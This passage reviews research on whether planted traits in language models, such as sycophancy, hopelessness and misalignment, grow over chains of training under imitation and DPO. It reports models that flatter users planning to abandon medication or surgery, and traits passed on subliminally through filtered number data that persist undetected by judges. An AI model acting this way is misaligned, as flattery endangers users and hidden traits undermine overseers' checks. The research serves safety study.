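A chain counts as growing if its highest score from the fourth cycle onwards beats the first model's by 15 points. This rule exaggerates growth, and using only 12 questions can add a lot more error. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 12 answers has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 10. A 15-point gap is then only 1.5 standard errors. The true error may be smaller because both models answer the same questions.

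An error in the first model's score is especially harmful because every later model is compared with it. If the judge scores the first model 10 points too low, the measured change in every later model will be 10 points too high.

The rule can also miss growth. The researchers chose the number of planting examples so that different first models passed 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, and a first model that scores above 85 cannot rise by 15.

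### Imitation on chat answers

Superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and trained each later model on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 planting examples, it faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Two more examples should, if anything, make the trait stronger, so this difference looks like chance.

Sampling error alone could produce large movements in chains this small. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait and the next model trains on 30 of them. The share typically moves by 9 percentage points per generation and by 18 over four generations. About one chain in five would have risen by at least 15 points by then. With 1,000 answers per generation, the typical movement over four generations is only 3 points. These figures assume that each answer shows the trait either fully or not at all, which maximizes the sampling error.

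As this calculation predicts for larger samples, Roe and colleagues found that the bliss score stayed roughly constant when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers. In another test, with enough examples to plant the tendency and a moderate number of answers per generation, the tendency persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

The results over those 20 cycles also limit how strong any pull back towards the original model could have been. A pull of 5% per cycle would have removed 64% of the planted trait by the end, and one of 1% would have removed 18%. Under the theory of iterated learning, a restarted chain should eventually lose a trait that the original model lacks, but more training text per generation weakens the pull. Twenty cycles may be too few to see a slow loss.

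Neither random wandering nor a steady pull explains the hopelessness results well. The original models showed little hopelessness, with scores of about 2 for Qwen3-4B and 4.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some chains reached scores of 83 to 99 or more, others with slightly different numbers of examples planting the tendency fell back to the original level, and few settled in between.

A tipping point would produce this split. In the hopelessness chains that the researchers reran, a first model passed 5 points with 14 planting examples, 40 with 16, and 80 with 18. If later models respond as steeply to the amount of hopelessness in their predecessor's answers, an amount slightly above some level would make a model more hopeless than its predecessor, and an amount slightly below it would make the model less hopeless. Chains would then run to one extreme or the other, like the nearly tied categories under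 sharpening. This explanation is a guess, but training models on mixtures with known shares of hopeless answers could test it.

### Why one rising curve is weak evidence

The reruns that reproduced growth in none of ten cases for superstitious optimism and five of ten for sycophancy belong to a larger set. In all of them, the researchers kept the amounts of data and the training settings the same, and either reused the original first model or retrained it:

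| Trait | Reruns that grew, same first model | Reruns that grew, retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted chains | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chains | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

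Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 reruns in the first column in which growth recurred. For the other traits, growth recurred in only 7 of 110 reruns (6%), even though the first model was identical.

When many chains are run, some will rise by chance, and looking only at those that rose selects for them. A rerun avoids this selection because nobody knows in advance which way it will go. Nothing in the original curve for superstitious optimism showed that it was unrepresentative. GPT-2's move to the political right calls for the same caution because the evidence comes mainly from one chain.

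The results with retrained first models are less decisive than they look, because the total of 1 in 170 includes both failures to plant the trait and cases where a planted trait didn't grow. Planting starts to work abruptly between 14 and 18 examples, so a retrained first model often didn't acquire the trait at all and had nothing to pass on.

A fairer test would be to retrain the first model several times, keep the versions that score about as high on hopelessness as the original, and start chains from those. If hopelessness grew in most of these chains, its growth would depend on the starting level. If it grew only in chains started from the original, some other quirk of that model would be responsible.

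### Imitation on documents

Pretraining text is mostly documents, so Roe and colleagues also ran chains in which models continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a national science competition. They planted tendencies toward bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The planted tendency grew in 12 of 270 chains (4%): five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for NVIDIA pessimism.

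A count of 12 in 270, or about 4%, is lower than false alarms alone might produce, since they came to 19% in the earlier example of a trait that never changes. The error in these scores may be smaller than in that example, or the traits may have tended to fade. Either way, the count is not evidence of a general tendency to grow.

Traits grew most clearly in Qwen3-32B with 30 documents per generation. With 50, the same traits held steady or faded. When the researchers reran the cases of growth with different batch sizes (how many texts the model sees before each update) and learning rates (how large each update is), the traits faded in most chains but still grew in several. Growth on documents may be somewhat more repeatable than growth on chat answers, but the two sets of reruns are hard to compare because the chat reruns changed only the random seed.

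### Preference training in continued and restarted chains

The results were different with DPO. The researchers first planted a trait in Qwen3-4B by training it on 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer came from the original model. In every later round, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. The researchers then trained the latest model on 40 to 160 of these pairs and used the resulting model to start the next round.

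In these continued chains, superstitious optimism and bliss started near the original model's level and rose, in some cases to the top of the scale. Superstitious optimism grew at all five strengths of the setting that keeps a model close to its starting point, as long as each round used at least 80 pairs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew very little.

When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and many pairs per round, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

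| Training | Restarted chains | Continued chains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation on chat answers | Growth rare, except for some hopelessness chains | Hopelessness much as in restarted chains |
| Imitation on documents | Growth in 12 of 270 chains | No growth |
| DPO | No growth in most settings | Strong for bliss and superstitious optimism, weaker for misanthropy, very small for misalignment |

Judging by this comparison, neither passing on the weights nor using DPO is enough on its own to make the tendency grow. The comparison is imperfect because the continued document chains used Qwen3-4B, which was not one of the four models in the restarted document chains. The DPO results also come only from Qwen3-4B, a small model. Roe and colleagues report no DPO reruns that change only the random seeds, so the evidence that this growth is reliable comes from its appearance across many settings.

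### What the rejected answers do

DPO teaches a model the difference between two sets of answers. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explain, suppose one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. The reward that best accounts for the labels is then

log(*p*_chosen(*y*)/*p*_rejected(*y*))

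where the two terms are the probabilities that the two models give to answer *y*. If the latest model is slightly more superstitious than the original, superstitious answers earn a higher reward, even if no pair contains an obvious example.

This makes it possible to work out roughly why restarting matters. Let *L* measure how far a model's odds of showing a trait exceed the original model's odds, on a logarithmic scale, so that *L* is 0 for the original. Suppose each round of DPO moves the model by a fraction *k* of the difference between the writers of the chosen and rejected answers. A continued chain adds this movement to the previous model:

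*L*_new = *L* + *kL* = (1 + *k*)*L*

A restarted chain adds *kL* to the original model, so its new lead over the original is *L*_new = *kL*. This lead shrinks unless *k* is at least 1, whereas the lead in a continued chain grows every round.

In this invented example, the original model shows the trait in 5% of its answers, the first model in 10%, and *k* is 0.5:

| Chain | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
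|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, original model writes rejected answers | 10% | 14% | 22% | 40% | 70% |
| Restarted, original model writes rejected answers | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Continued, the model before the latest writes rejected answers | 10% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 18% |

Roe and colleagues also tried the arrangement in the bottom row and again found reliable growth. In the calculation, such growth levels off if *k* is below 1 and continues if *k* is 1 or more, so longer chains would help show how strong the push is.

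Imitation changes the model only through sampling error and the choice of decoder, which would explain why the tendency did not grow in continued chains on documents.

Evidence from a single round of training supports this account of the rejected answers. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model gives a correct answer to a factual question and then abandons it when the user objects. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, this rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. They then trained 15 versions, using different pairs of models to write the answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained versions' rates.

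Before training, the model gave in 12% of the time. After DPO with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing the rejected ones, it gave in 35% of the time. With the labels swapped, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

The models that wrote these pairs also differed in size and ability, so the trained models may have learned a broader difference that accompanies giving in to users. But the swap leaves the texts unchanged, so it is strong evidence that the direction of the comparison matters.

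The tendency grows in Roe and colleagues' DPO chains partly because every round labels the latest model's answers as better than the original's, whatever they contain, as if users always preferred the newest model. Real users might like a little more optimism but object to a lot more. The experiment shows that a constant preference can compound when a developer keeps updating the same weights, but it doesn't measure whether people have such a preference.

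The researchers suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. Restarting would also discard anything useful the model learned in earlier rounds, so a developer would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of restarting.

### Did the output narrow as the trait grew?

If DPO had simply made a few stock answers more common, the model's word choice should have become more predictable. Roe and colleagues checked this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. A model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2.

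In the superstitious-optimism chains, the branching factor at first rose along with the trait. It later fell sharply in the three chains where coherence also dropped steeply. The initial rise is evidence against narrowing as the cause of the trait's growth, which makes superstitious optimism one of the better candidates for a directional shift.

However, the measure covers only uncertainty about the next token, not how much whole answers differ. A model could use many different mystical phrases and still give the same kind of mystical reply to every question. Comparing answers to different questions in each round would show whether that happened.

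Sentence length changed more clearly. In the DPO chain that the researchers examined most closely, the average number of characters per sentence had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. A sample answer about panic is grammatical but monotonous, consisting largely of very short reassurances such as "Let it pass."

### Does lost coherence limit growth?

Roe and colleagues argue that a trait's growth tends to be self-defeating, because a model that expresses the trait very strongly also becomes incoherent and so less useful. The clearest example is the superstitious-optimism chain that ended in strings of lucky emojis. In the hopelessness chains, Llama-3.3-70B repeated apologies, and Qwen3-4B often repeated single tokens or the user's question.

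To keep repetition from lowering perplexity, the researchers also measured it on short slices of text taken without the preceding passage.

The researchers' own sycophancy results are a counterexample. In chat chains where sycophancy grew strongly, the answers became formulaic praise but stayed fluent. The models applauded users who planned to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A check for broken text would probably have passed these answers, although they are more dangerous than broken text such as a row of emojis. The researchers acknowledge that the DPO chains are also a partial exception, since many kept high coherence scores while the trait grew.

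Growth and incoherence may also occur together because a small training set causes both. The chat and document chains in which a trait grew had mostly trained on a few dozen texts per generation, and with so little text a repeated phrase can easily take over. The researchers illustrate the trade-off with five chains chosen because a trait had grown. To show that growth itself damages coherence, they would need to compare these with chains of the same size in which the trait held steady or faded.

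Outside these chains, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that two models of 14 billion parameters became steadily less safe over repeated rounds of self-training but kept their ability at mathematics and at following instructions. Keeping general ability therefore doesn't ensure that a model stays safe. However, the training included a harmless cue, which added a pressure toward change that is absent from plain imitation.

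### Scale, and what later work adds

Roe and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small. They trained add-on weights instead of whole models, used short single-question exchanges, and passed on at most about a thousand examples per generation. Adding ten or a hundred times more examples seemed to make less and less difference, but they warn that this may not hold for pretraining.

Some design choices should have made growth easier to find. The examples used to plant traits were extreme, the later models trained almost entirely on model-written text, and the questions gave many traits a chance to appear. This strengthens the finding that imitation rarely makes traits grow. Weak natural tendencies could still behave differently from strong planted ones, especially if there is a tipping point.

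No direct replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. The closest follow-up, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of restarted chains. Only the first model in each chain, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on text about owls. It then continued thousands of number sequences, and a filter removed every output that contained a word. Each later model trained only on the previous model's numbers. Earlier research showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through such data, an effect called subliminal learning.

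The tendency to mention owls faded over ten generations but did not disappear. When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls in every answer. This fell to 55.6% at generation 1, about 30% at generation 5 and 21.1% at generation 10, averaged over three chains. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The relative decline slowed from about 14% per generation to about 7%, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero or level off above it.

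Vo and colleagues picked two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the first model's output passed the filter, so the chains were not a random sample. Across eight first models that all mentioned owls in every answer, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. As in the reruns of planted traits, models with the same score could have very different successors.

A model that scored zero could still carry the trait. Without the standard instructions that precede a user's question, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their internal activity, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a prompt, was still shifted from the original model's in the same direction as that of the owl-loving first models. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made the original mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the standard instructions.

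A trait that a judge records as faded could therefore still be present and show up under other conditions. The DPO chains are consistent with this, because their first models scored about the same as the original and the traits rose only later. Vo and colleagues propose repeating their experiment in a continued chain with preference training. This would test whether a tendency that fades under imitation can grow under preference training, using a different trait and model.
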